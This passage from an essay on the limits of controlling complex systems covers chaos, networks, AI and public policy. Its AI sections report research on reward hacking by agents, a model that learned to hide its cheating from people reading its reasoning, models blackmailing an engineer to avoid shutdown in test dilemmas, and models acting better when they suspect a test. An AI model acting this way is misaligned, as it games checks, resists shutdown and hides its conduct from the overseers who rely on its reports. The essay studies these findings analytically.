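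A gamekeeper who can change fertility by less than 3% has to wait until the population comes within about 0.01 of 0.75, which takes about 140 steps on average. For animals that breed once a year, that is about 140 years, longer than a gamekeeper's career. With adjustments a tenth of the size, the wait is about ten times as long.

The method of Ott and colleagues can work from past measurements, without equations for the system. By the end of 1990, experimenters had used it to hold a chaotically swaying metal ribbon on either of two cycles and to switch between them at will. But the ribbon moved in a simple pattern that they could measure at every step. A large enough shock knocks a system off its cycle, and the controller must then wait for it to come close to the cycle again. The method also offers only the cycles that the system already has, so a government could not use it to make an economy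 do something new.

### Controlling a network from a few points

In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási asked how many points in a network someone must control directly to control all of it. They defined control as the ability to move the network from any state to any other. Researchers rarely know how strong the links in a real network are, so Liu and his colleagues looked for an answer that holds for almost any strengths.

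*Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) explains that the answer depends on the largest set of links in which no two share a starting point or an end point. Every node that no link in this set points to needs its own outside signal. Liu and colleagues called these driver nodes. In a chain where A influences B and B influences C, both links belong to the set, so only A needs a signal. If a manager influences three employees, all three links start at the manager, so the set can contain only one of them. The manager and two of the employees then need their own signals, because a single message from the manager moves all three employees together.

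Liu and colleagues found that dense, evenly connected networks need few driver nodes, and that these tend not to be the hubs. They also found that networks of genes that regulate one another are especially hard to control, because about 80% of the genes need a signal.

*Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011) argues that these results leave out how each node behaves by itself. Once the model includes this, a single signal sent to every node is enough to control the network. For example, two employees might receive the same messages but forget them at different rates, so that after each step one remembers 90% of what he knew and the other 50%. The same two messages, one of strength 2.5 followed by one of −1.25, then leave the first employee at 1 (0.9 × 2.5 − 1.25) and the second at 0 (0.5 × 2.5 − 1.25).

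The example also shows that a controllable system can be hard to control in practice. If the second employee remembers 89% instead of 50%, the manager needs messages of strength 100 and −89 to get the same result. The pair is still mathematically controllable, but a small mistake in either message would spoil the result.

Other objections concern the model and the goal. The theory assumes that effects are proportional to their causes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) places the activity on the links instead of the nodes and gets significantly different results for the same networks. And few controllers want to be able to reach every possible state. Franz-Josef Müller and Andreas Schuppert pointed out in 2011 that biologists can turn an ordinary cell into a stem cell with a handful of genes. The cell has a few stable states, and the biologists only have to push it from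 one to another.

### Programs that nobody can check

The theorems so far concern how much a controller must know, observe or do. Computer programs present an older obstacle, since some questions about them cannot be answered by any general method. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every question about what programs compute, except those whose answer is the same for all programs.

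*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. It argues that to contain such an AI, people would need a procedure that works out whether its actions will harm anyone. But the AI could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, so the procedure would have to cover every program.

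Suppose a checker could always correctly predict whether a program will do harm. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and does something harmful if P ever stops. The new program would do harm exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

This proof hardly depends on intelligence. It applies just as well to a checker for spreadsheets or computer games, which are programs people use without much fear. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it leaves open whether someone can prove a particular program safe. For example, any programmer can see that a program which counts to ten and then quits will stop, even though nobody can write a general test for whether programs stop.

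The usual reply to Alfonseca and colleagues is therefore that people can choose to build only systems they can verify. This is possible for some demanding software. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. They had designed seL4 with the proof in mind.

A checker that always reaches a verdict and never passes a harmful program must reject some harmless ones, because otherwise it would be the perfect checker that the theorem rules out. Designers who use only programs that pass such a checker will have to give up some systems that would have been both safe and useful. They also need a definition of harm precise enough for a proof, and that definition, like a proxy, may leave out something that people care about.

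## Do AI systems bear the arguments out?

A proof that software meets its specification is little help if the specification itself is wrong. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried about this in 1960, when the most impressive learning machines played checkers. AI researchers have since tested parts of his argument and of the other arguments about control on real systems.

### Wiener's warning

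*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener thought people might always be able to work out eventually what such a machine was doing, but perhaps only long after it had finished.

One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy. Another was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to practise on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring rules of the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a strategy that wins under those rules but destroys the country.

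In both examples the purpose is wrong and the correction comes too late. Wiener compared the people in charge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body. An off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. So if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, we need to be certain that we have given it the goal we want and not "a colorful imitation of it". The warning depends on that condition, because an owner who counts his unsold bottles every Friday can set the wrong target and lose only a week's production.

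### Neural networks as complex systems

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied the argument from interdependence to neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Developers adjust the strength of the connections until the network does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Steinhardt argued that neural networks, like markets and ecosystems, adapt to attempts to control them, and that engineers' usual methods, such as backups and separate modules, will not be enough.

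One objection is that, unlike the people in a market, the units of a network are not agents. Steinhardt replied that groups of units might come to behave like agents, and that the network is part of a larger system of users, companies and other AI. One reader found the argument partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. The reader also pointed out that most of the examples were first attempts at control, and that controllers can learn from failure. The AI model GPT-4 drafted the examples on Steinhardt's instructions, which suggests that people have at least some control over it.

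The analogy proves little by itself, but experiments can test the advice Steinhardt drew from it. He warned against training a system with error-prone evaluators and improving them later, since the system could learn to fool the bad ones and then gradually get better at it. He also thought developers should not expect a little extra training at the end to fix a badly behaved model.

### Optimising a reward model

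Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, and use the replies to train a reward model, a second network that predicts people's preferences. They then optimise the chatbot to score highly on the reward model, which is a proxy for what people want.

Finding out when this does harm would require people's opinions on an enormous number of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the expense by replacing the people with a large "gold" reward model and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters each, on most of these comparisons.

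They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

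R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. But d grows slowly with the number of answers, n, because d² is roughly ln n − 1. If the best result comes from choosing among 100 answers, the gain would disappear only at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

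Bell-curve errors that are independent of the goal cannot explain the fall, because with such errors selection always helps, as in the first hiring test described earlier. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

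Larger proxies and more data reduced the harm. A penalty for moving away from the chatbot's usual answers did no better than simply stopping early, though the team suspected that this depended on their settings. Fresh feedback looks more promising. For reinforcement learning the formula was

R = d(α − β ln d).

If developers covered the distance at which R is highest in three equal stages instead of one, and trained a new reward model before each stage, the formula implies that the gain would be about twice as large (1 + ln 3 ≈ 2.1 times). Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

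The gold model was a neural network of the same design as the proxies, so the two may have agreed more than a proxy and real people would. The experiment also could not show what happens when a system actively manipulates its proxy, because the chatbots of 2022 were not capable enough to try.

More recent work asks how much optimisation a proxy can stand, given the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Leaving out constants, they found that the best achievable gain is proportional to

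√min(K, ln M),

where K is d² and M is the number of comparisons. Optimising harder helps only until K reaches about ln M. Every tenfold increase in data therefore allows K to rise by the same 2.3, much as every tenfold improvement in measuring today's weather adds the same few days to a forecast. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the safe K but raises the gain by only 41%.

The proof behind this formula makes the unrealistic assumption that the quality of one answer is independent of the quality of another. But the formula also fitted the experiments with real text, accounting for 97 to 99% of the variation. For a proxy of this kind, Aouad and colleagues have come close to a rule for when to stop, which Strathern's maxim lacks.

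### Agents that cheat

Developers now train AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, partly by rewarding them for results that a computer can check. This can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the check instead of doing the task.

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes a *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

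| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The most capable models are among those that cheat least, which would be surprising if strong optimisation made cheating unavoidable. Developers' practices evidently matter a great deal. Google's two models suggest that one company can improve quickly, though they may differ in size and purpose as well as age.

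Even the lowest rate is far from full control, since an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs would cheat 8,000 times in a million similar tasks. The main reason to care about small dishonesties is given in the title of another report on these results, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). According to InternetUA, research that Anthropic published in August found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

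If so, the cheating rate is a useful warning sign, and developers have a reason to lower it in whatever way is easiest. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

### Penalising the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning too.

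*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results in which words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of the model's cheats that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start, 11 of them silently. If cheating rose in line with the signs in the solutions, the model would cheat 126 times at the end, 46 of them silently. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would think the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown by a quarter. In a comparable run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less.

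This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it does not require any intention to deceive. Training strengthens whatever behavior gets more reward, and silent cheating got more than open cheating. The result also supports Steinhardt's warning about flawed evaluators, though we cannot tell from a single small run how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The remedy is fairly simple, which is to keep the reasoning out of the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who follow this policy give up a tempting form of control so that the reasoning remains a source of information.

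### Training on the test

A test can lose its value in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic found that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. It used models initially trained before the dilemmas were published, so that training could not have included descriptions of them.

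Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

However, training on cases that resembled the blackmail test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without doing much to prevent it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

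In another set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These matched the best result of the test-like examples with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model did better in the separate audit. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its "constitution", a document in which Anthropic explains how it wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

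The reasons clearly mattered, but the advice examples also put the AI in a different situation from the test, so the comparison does not show which difference made the improvement carry over. In another experiment, the team cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% using documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which had little in common with the test.

Goodhart's law is useful in practice here because it implies that training on something other than the test helps keep the test informative. The results give less support to Steinhardt's doubts about late repairs, since a modest amount of extra training changed how the model behaved in situations quite unlike the training examples.

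### Models that suspect a test

Test results are also less informative if a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. A model may detect a test from its artificial scenario even if its training data didn't describe the test.

A hypothetical model shows how much difference this could make. It breaks the rules in 1% of the cases it classifies as likely tests and in 30% of the rest. If it classifies 95% of the testers' cases as likely tests, they will measure a rate of about 2.5%. If it classifies only 10% of the cases in its real work that way, it will break the rules in about 27% of them.

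These numbers are invented, and suspicion may make no difference. Researchers can compare cases with and without it, but if only 50 cases in 1,000 are free of suspicion, they have few to compare the rest against. They could also train the model to stop mentioning its suspicions, but Google's experience suggests that it might then keep them without writing them down.

Bevan and Hood had the same difficulty with English hospitals, whose reported waiting times improved more than the waits patients described in surveys. For AI, the equivalent of those surveys is a record of what models do in ordinary use, collected by someone with no stake in the result.

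### What tests of single models leave out

These experiments support Goodhart's law as he originally stated it, which describes a tendency that appears under pressure, but not the stronger claim that attempts to control AI usually fail. Developers who tried to reduce cheating seem to have reduced it a great deal.

Research on AI systems has hardly addressed Hayek's argument from knowledge. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by using a gold model to define what was good. Real developers have no such model, and the people they ask disagree with one another and often do not know what they want until they see it. Testing Hayek's argument would require letting an AI system make decisions for a large organisation, such as a hospital group, and checking whether it did better than local managers who had information it lacked.

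Wiener's point about speed is also mostly untested. Researchers usually grade an agent's work after it has finished, and they can't tell from a cheating rate whether a supervisor could have noticed the problem and stopped the agent in time. They would need to measure how long the harm took and how long the supervisor took to react.

### AI among firms and states

Most tests also examine one system at a time, whereas the argument from interdependence is about what happens when many systems interact. Some evidence of such effects comes from simple software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms around 2017. In places with two stations, profit margins rose only if both used the algorithms. A regulator who examined either station's software alone could easily have found nothing wrong.

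In another loop, people publish AI-written text on the internet, and developers train new models on it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each generation of models learns only from the output of the last, the models get worse and rare cases disappear first. A simple way to see why is to draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, measure their variance, draw 100 new numbers from a bell curve with that variance, and repeat. A small sample tends to miss the extremes, so the variance, measured as the average squared distance from the sample's mean, shrinks by an average of 1% each round. After 100 rounds, an average of about 37% of the original variance is left.

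Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that models can avoid this collapse if developers keep the original data and add the new text to it. This fairly ordinary precaution removes much of the danger created by the connection, as the batteries did in Korkali's simulated power grid.

Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen argue in a 2025 paper on complexity theory and AI that AI and its surroundings have the typical features of complex systems, including feedback loops and cascades. They also argue that AI's growing links to critical infrastructure could spread failures. They recommend that governments intervene early, design institutions that can adapt, and decide in advance what level of risk will trigger action.

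The case for acting early comes partly from public health. If infections double every three days, a government that waits two weeks for better evidence faces about 25 times as many. The reasoning is sound for harms that grow this way, such as a self-spreading computer virus. It is weaker for harms that grow slowly or that people can reverse, where waiting does less damage and an early rule may turn out to be wrong. Kolt and his colleagues base their principles on analogy, and nobody has yet compared results between governments that follow them and governments that don't.

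The most ambitious argument of this kind is the theory of gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues set out in January 2025. It holds that people could lose influence over companies, states and cultures even if AI never rebels. On this view, these institutions serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people. The changes also reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws can make it easier to replace more workers.

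Kulveit and his colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose power this way if developers could make individual systems do as intended at little extra cost. He reasoned that people could then ask their own AI systems to warn them and act for them.

Competition is the best answer to Greenblatt. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, even if its owners would prefer that every company kept people in charge. Every AI system could then obey its owner perfectly and still help produce a result that no owner wanted, just as drivers who each take the quickest route can make everyone's journey longer. But people sometimes solve such problems with laws, as they did with limits on working hours, and good advice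 from AI could help them do it again.

Kulveit and his colleagues compare the danger to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison does not clearly support their argument. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. In a 2011 study of oil-producing countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic, although other researchers disagree. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in most democracies take great care not to offend them because they vote.

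But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and no country has yet had to manage without the protection those workers provide. If the theory is right, governments will become less responsive to voters as AI takes over more of the work. Political scientists already measure how closely laws follow public opinion, so they could test this, but they would need many years of data and a way to separate AI's influence from everything else that changes politics.

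## Have large deliberate interventions worked?

Historians and economists have decades of data on past attempts to change a whole society or ecosystem. Some attempts contributed to mass death, while others ended dangers that had seemed permanent.

### Sparrows in China

In 1958 the Chinese government set out to exterminate flies, mosquitoes, rats and sparrows. The first three spread disease, and sparrows ate grain. Officials and volunteers smashed eggs, tore down nests and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years. But sparrows feed their chicks largely on insects, and by 1959 there were reports of insects swarming across the countryside.

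*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the killing of sparrows contributed to the famine of 1959–1961, in which between 16.5 and 45 million people died. Nobody had counted the sparrows beforehand, so the researchers used modern bird sightings and environmental data to estimate how well each county suited them. They then compared how harvests changed after 1957 in more and less suitable counties. They took the harvest figures from local histories compiled decades later, because officials at the time had inflated theirs to meet targets.

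Before 1958, harvests in the two groups had followed similar paths. During the campaign and the famine, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Frank and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the crop losses during the famine and about 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5% of the total, to the campaign.

The national totals are less certain than the local pattern because they rest on the assumption that losses rise linearly with suitability. The team had no county records of insect outbreaks and had to infer the cause. Most of the extra deaths came in 1960. With one of the two measures of suitability, the estimated average effect on deaths over 1958–1961 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

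Killing sparrows would probably not have caused so many deaths by itself. The government took part of each county's grain and apparently expected harvests to improve without sparrows. So it demanded more from counties with good sparrow habitat, just as their harvests were falling. In 1960 a vice-premier was still claiming that yields were "growing steadily".

Scientists had anticipated the second-order effects, although the development economics site VoxDev blames the catastrophe on a failure to do so. The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao Zedong that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. After the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent him a report on what sparrows eat, Mao ended the killing in the spring of 1960, when there were hardly any left.

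Popper's account of planners who stop hearing criticism therefore fits the campaign better than Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge does. The government had almost complete control over the number of sparrows, and it did great harm by reducing it. A trial in a few counties might have exposed the mistake within a summer or two.

### Rats and cobras

Hanoi's rat bounty is much less well documented. In 1902, with plague spreading through Asia, the French colonial government hired men to hunt rats in the city's sewers. According to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, the hunters killed 20,112 rats on 21 June alone. The government also offered residents a cent for each tail. Culture Trip's *The Story Behind Hanoi's Rat Massacre of 1902* reports that people then cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, smuggled rats into the city and farmed them. The government then cancelled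 the bounty.

There is evidence of cheating, but none that Hanoi ended up with more rats than it would otherwise have had, because nobody counted the living rats. A plague outbreak killed at least 263 people in 1906, but that was four years later and could have had many causes.

The evidence for the story of India's cobra bounty is weaker still. In the usual version, people in Delhi bred cobras to collect the bounty, then released them when the British stopped paying. The German economist Horst Siebert made the story famous with his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. The British did pay rewards for dead snakes in nineteenth-century India, but nobody seems to have produced a contemporary record of large-scale breeding in Delhi, let alone of a mass release.

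### Smallpox

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. It was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease. The last person to catch it naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million.

At first the plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population wherever smallpox remained. Suppose each patient would infect five others if nobody were immune. If a share v of the population is immune, each patient infects

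5(1 − v)

others. Once v is above 80%, this is less than one and the disease dies out. But parts of India had outbreaks despite high reported coverage, partly because vaccinators met their quotas by vaccinating the same schoolchildren again and again.

In December 1966 a team in eastern Nigeria led by the American doctor William Foege ran short of smallpox vaccine. They looked for patients and vaccinated the people around each one, and this worked so well that WHO built its strategy on it. If only half the population is immune, each patient in the example infects 2.5 others. If health workers prevent 70% of those infections, the number falls to 0.75. At that rate, 1,000 new cases in one round of infection fall to about 56 after ten more rounds, or roughly five months. The workers don't have to predict where smallpox will appear next, as long as they find it quickly.

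The campaign's leaders also judged progress by counting smallpox cases instead of vaccinations, which kept the measure close to the goal. In India they paid people who reported a case. This was a bounty too, but it is much harder to produce smallpox cases than to breed rats, and health workers checked the reports.

Smallpox was an unusually easy target. It had no animal host, patients had an obvious rash, and survivors were normally immune for life. The vaccine worked even a few days after exposure, and the virus never evolved to escape it. Malaria had none of these weaknesses. WHO had launched a campaign to eradicate it in 1955, relying heavily on the insecticide DDT, but mosquitoes became resistant. In Sri Lanka, cases fell from nearly 3 million in 1946 to fewer than 20 in 1963. After the government stopped spraying, they rose again to about half a million in 1969.

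Even with smallpox, WHO did not control everything that mattered. The historian Paul Greenough documented vaccinators in South Asia who broke into homes and vaccinated people by force. After countries stopped vaccinating, people also gradually lost their protection against mpox, a related but usually milder disease that has since become more common. Few people would give up the eradication of smallpox to avoid these effects.

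### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were standard in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and every country has since joined. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, these countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

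The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the results every four years. In their latest full assessment, from 2022, they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

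The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air. It says recovery remains on track, and that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak levels from around the year 2000.

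A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could profit from selling substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and created a fund to help poorer members comply. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from almost every part of the economy, and for decades the alternatives to fossil fuels were expensive. Countries have negotiated about it since the early 1990s, but global emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990.

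Unlike the planters of Saxony's spruce forests, governments don't have to wait decades to check whether their intervention is working. The ozone layer takes that long to recover, but scientists can measure the chemicals in the air much sooner, without relying on what countries report. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although countries reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

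The treaty also had an unintended effect. Companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs as well. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), these cuts should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Another problem comes from an exemption for chemicals that factories use to make other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape into the air and that use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that about 3.6% escapes and that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. These figures come from *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions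 by about seven years.

Governments can still close this loophole, but they may become slower to notice the next one. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track recovery is disappearing. The treaty's members met in November 2026 but could not agree on how to set up new monitoring stations.

### What happens on average

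In 1987 the American sociologist Peter Rossi proposed, as an "iron law" of evaluation, that the expected net effect of any large social programme is zero. The net effect is the difference between what happens with the programme and what would have happened without it. If 60% of the people on a training scheme find jobs, but so do 60% of similar people without training, the scheme has no net effect. Rossi added that the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely it is to show no net effect.

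He was partly joking, but later evidence comes fairly close to his claim. In 2019 Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis collected 141 large randomised trials of educational programmes in Britain and the United States. The average gain was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

Nudges, such as reminders or reworded letters, are meant to change people's choices without forbidding anything or changing prices much. In 2022 Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published studies of nudges with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two units that work with American government bodies. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the published studies and 1.4 points in the units' trials.

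DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. Suppose a nudge really adds 1 point, and small trials measure its effect with a standard error of 2 points. Only results above about 3.9 points are then statistically significant, and those results average 4.8 points. A journal that published only those results would make the nudge look almost five times as effective as it is.

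On average, these samples show small gains, so Rossi's figure of zero is slightly too pessimistic. There is also no sign that interventions usually backfire. Even a gain of 1.4 points is worth having when it requires only changing a letter, since a million letters would bring 14,000 more responses. But some programmes do backfire. In the United States, several organisations took teenagers to prisons to frighten them away from crime, and a review of nine randomised trials found that the visits made them more likely to offend.

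Researchers can rarely randomise anything as large as the Montreal Protocol, so these trials mostly cover modest changes. In 2020, Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser compared the costs and benefits of 133 American policy changes, including bigger ones. Many that invested in the health and education of poor children eventually paid for themselves, partly because the children later paid more tax. But the sample includes only policies that somebody had managed to study convincingly, so it isn't random either.

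Big projects do much worse when judged against their own plans. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies how such projects go wrong, has data on more than 16,000 of them, from dams to Olympic Games. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their deadline, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. This is good evidence that large projects usually fail to deliver everything in their plans. It doesn't show that they usually make things worse, because a railway that opens late and over budget may still be far better than none.

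### Stock arguments against reform

The economist Albert Hirschman thought people were too quick to claim that reforms fail. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he described three arguments that opponents had used against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. The perversity argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Critics of English poor relief said in the early nineteenth century that it made people poor, and Charles Murray said much the same about American welfare in 1984. The futility argument is that a reform will change nothing, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger a valuable earlier achievement. Hirschman classed Hayek's warning that planning threatens freedom as a jeopardy argument.

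Hirschman pointed out that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to reconcile. If society is so rigid that a reform changes nothing, the same reform could hardly make things much worse. He also admitted that reformers have stock arguments of their own, such as the claim that disaster will follow if nobody acts.

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon replied that an argument can be common and still be true. Zhu Xi's warning about the sparrows was a perversity argument, and he was right. Hirschman's list can't refute a particular objection, but it is a good reason to ask for details, because someone could say of any reform, including the ones that worked, that it would have unintended consequences. Zhu Xi could say what sparrows ate and where a similar campaign had failed, and he asked for more research before the government went ahead.

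### Starting from simple systems

Works in Progress' *Magical systems thinking* (2025) makes the broad claim that complex systems always "kick back", but it mainly criticizes the confidence of analysts who think they can map a whole system and then fix it. Its main example is Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1956 he helped a refrigerator factory that kept swinging between shortages and gluts because each step between customer and factory added delays and exaggerated changes in demand. Forrester reduced the swings by having the factory plan production from longer-term sales and by passing information along faster.

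In 1970 Jay Forrester built a model of the world. In most of its scenarios, an irreversible decline in living standards had begun by 2025. In fact, the world economy is about five times as large as it was in 1970, and the death rate from air pollution almost halved between 1990 and 2021.

A former student of Forrester's objected in the comments on the essay that Forrester never presented the model's output as a precise forecast. Another reader thought the predictions had failed because governments acted on them, as in Merton's example of Marx. The essay's author replied that all of Forrester's scenarios were more pessimistic than what happened, and that Forrester clearly believed growth had to change course. This reply is convincing because, although governments reduced some kinds of pollution, the growth that worried Forrester continued.

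The essay recommends a rule from the paediatrician John Gall, who wrote in 1975 that every complex system that works has evolved from a simple one that worked. He added that a complex system designed from scratch never works and "cannot be patched up". The Montreal Protocol fits the first half of the rule. It began with eight substances and a plan to halve the use of CFCs. Governments later extended it to about a hundred substances and turned most of the cuts into bans.

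The second half is wrong. The essay lists HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website that failed at launch in October 2013, among its examples of systems their designers couldn't control. But a repair team had the site working for most users within about two months, and roughly 8 million people signed up through it and similar state sites by the following spring. Some of the essay's successes don't fit the rule well either, because the American programmes to build long-range missiles in the 1950s and Covid vaccines in 2020 weren't simple. They are better evidence for giving a new organisation plenty of money, clear authority and freedom from the usual procedures. The vaccine programme also backed six candidates at once, so nobody had to know in advance which would work.

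Starting small is still sensible when there is time, because early mistakes do less damage. It works less well when the benefit depends on scale. For example, a country that banned CFCs while others kept using them would barely have protected the ozone layer above it.

### Which cases people remember

People have repeated the cobra story for decades, though there is hardly any evidence for it, perhaps because it is short and funny and makes the authorities look foolish. Successes are often less memorable, and many consist of something bad not happening. Few people tell stories about iodised salt, which prevents brain damage in babies, and a year without a fatal airline crash gets far less attention than one crash.

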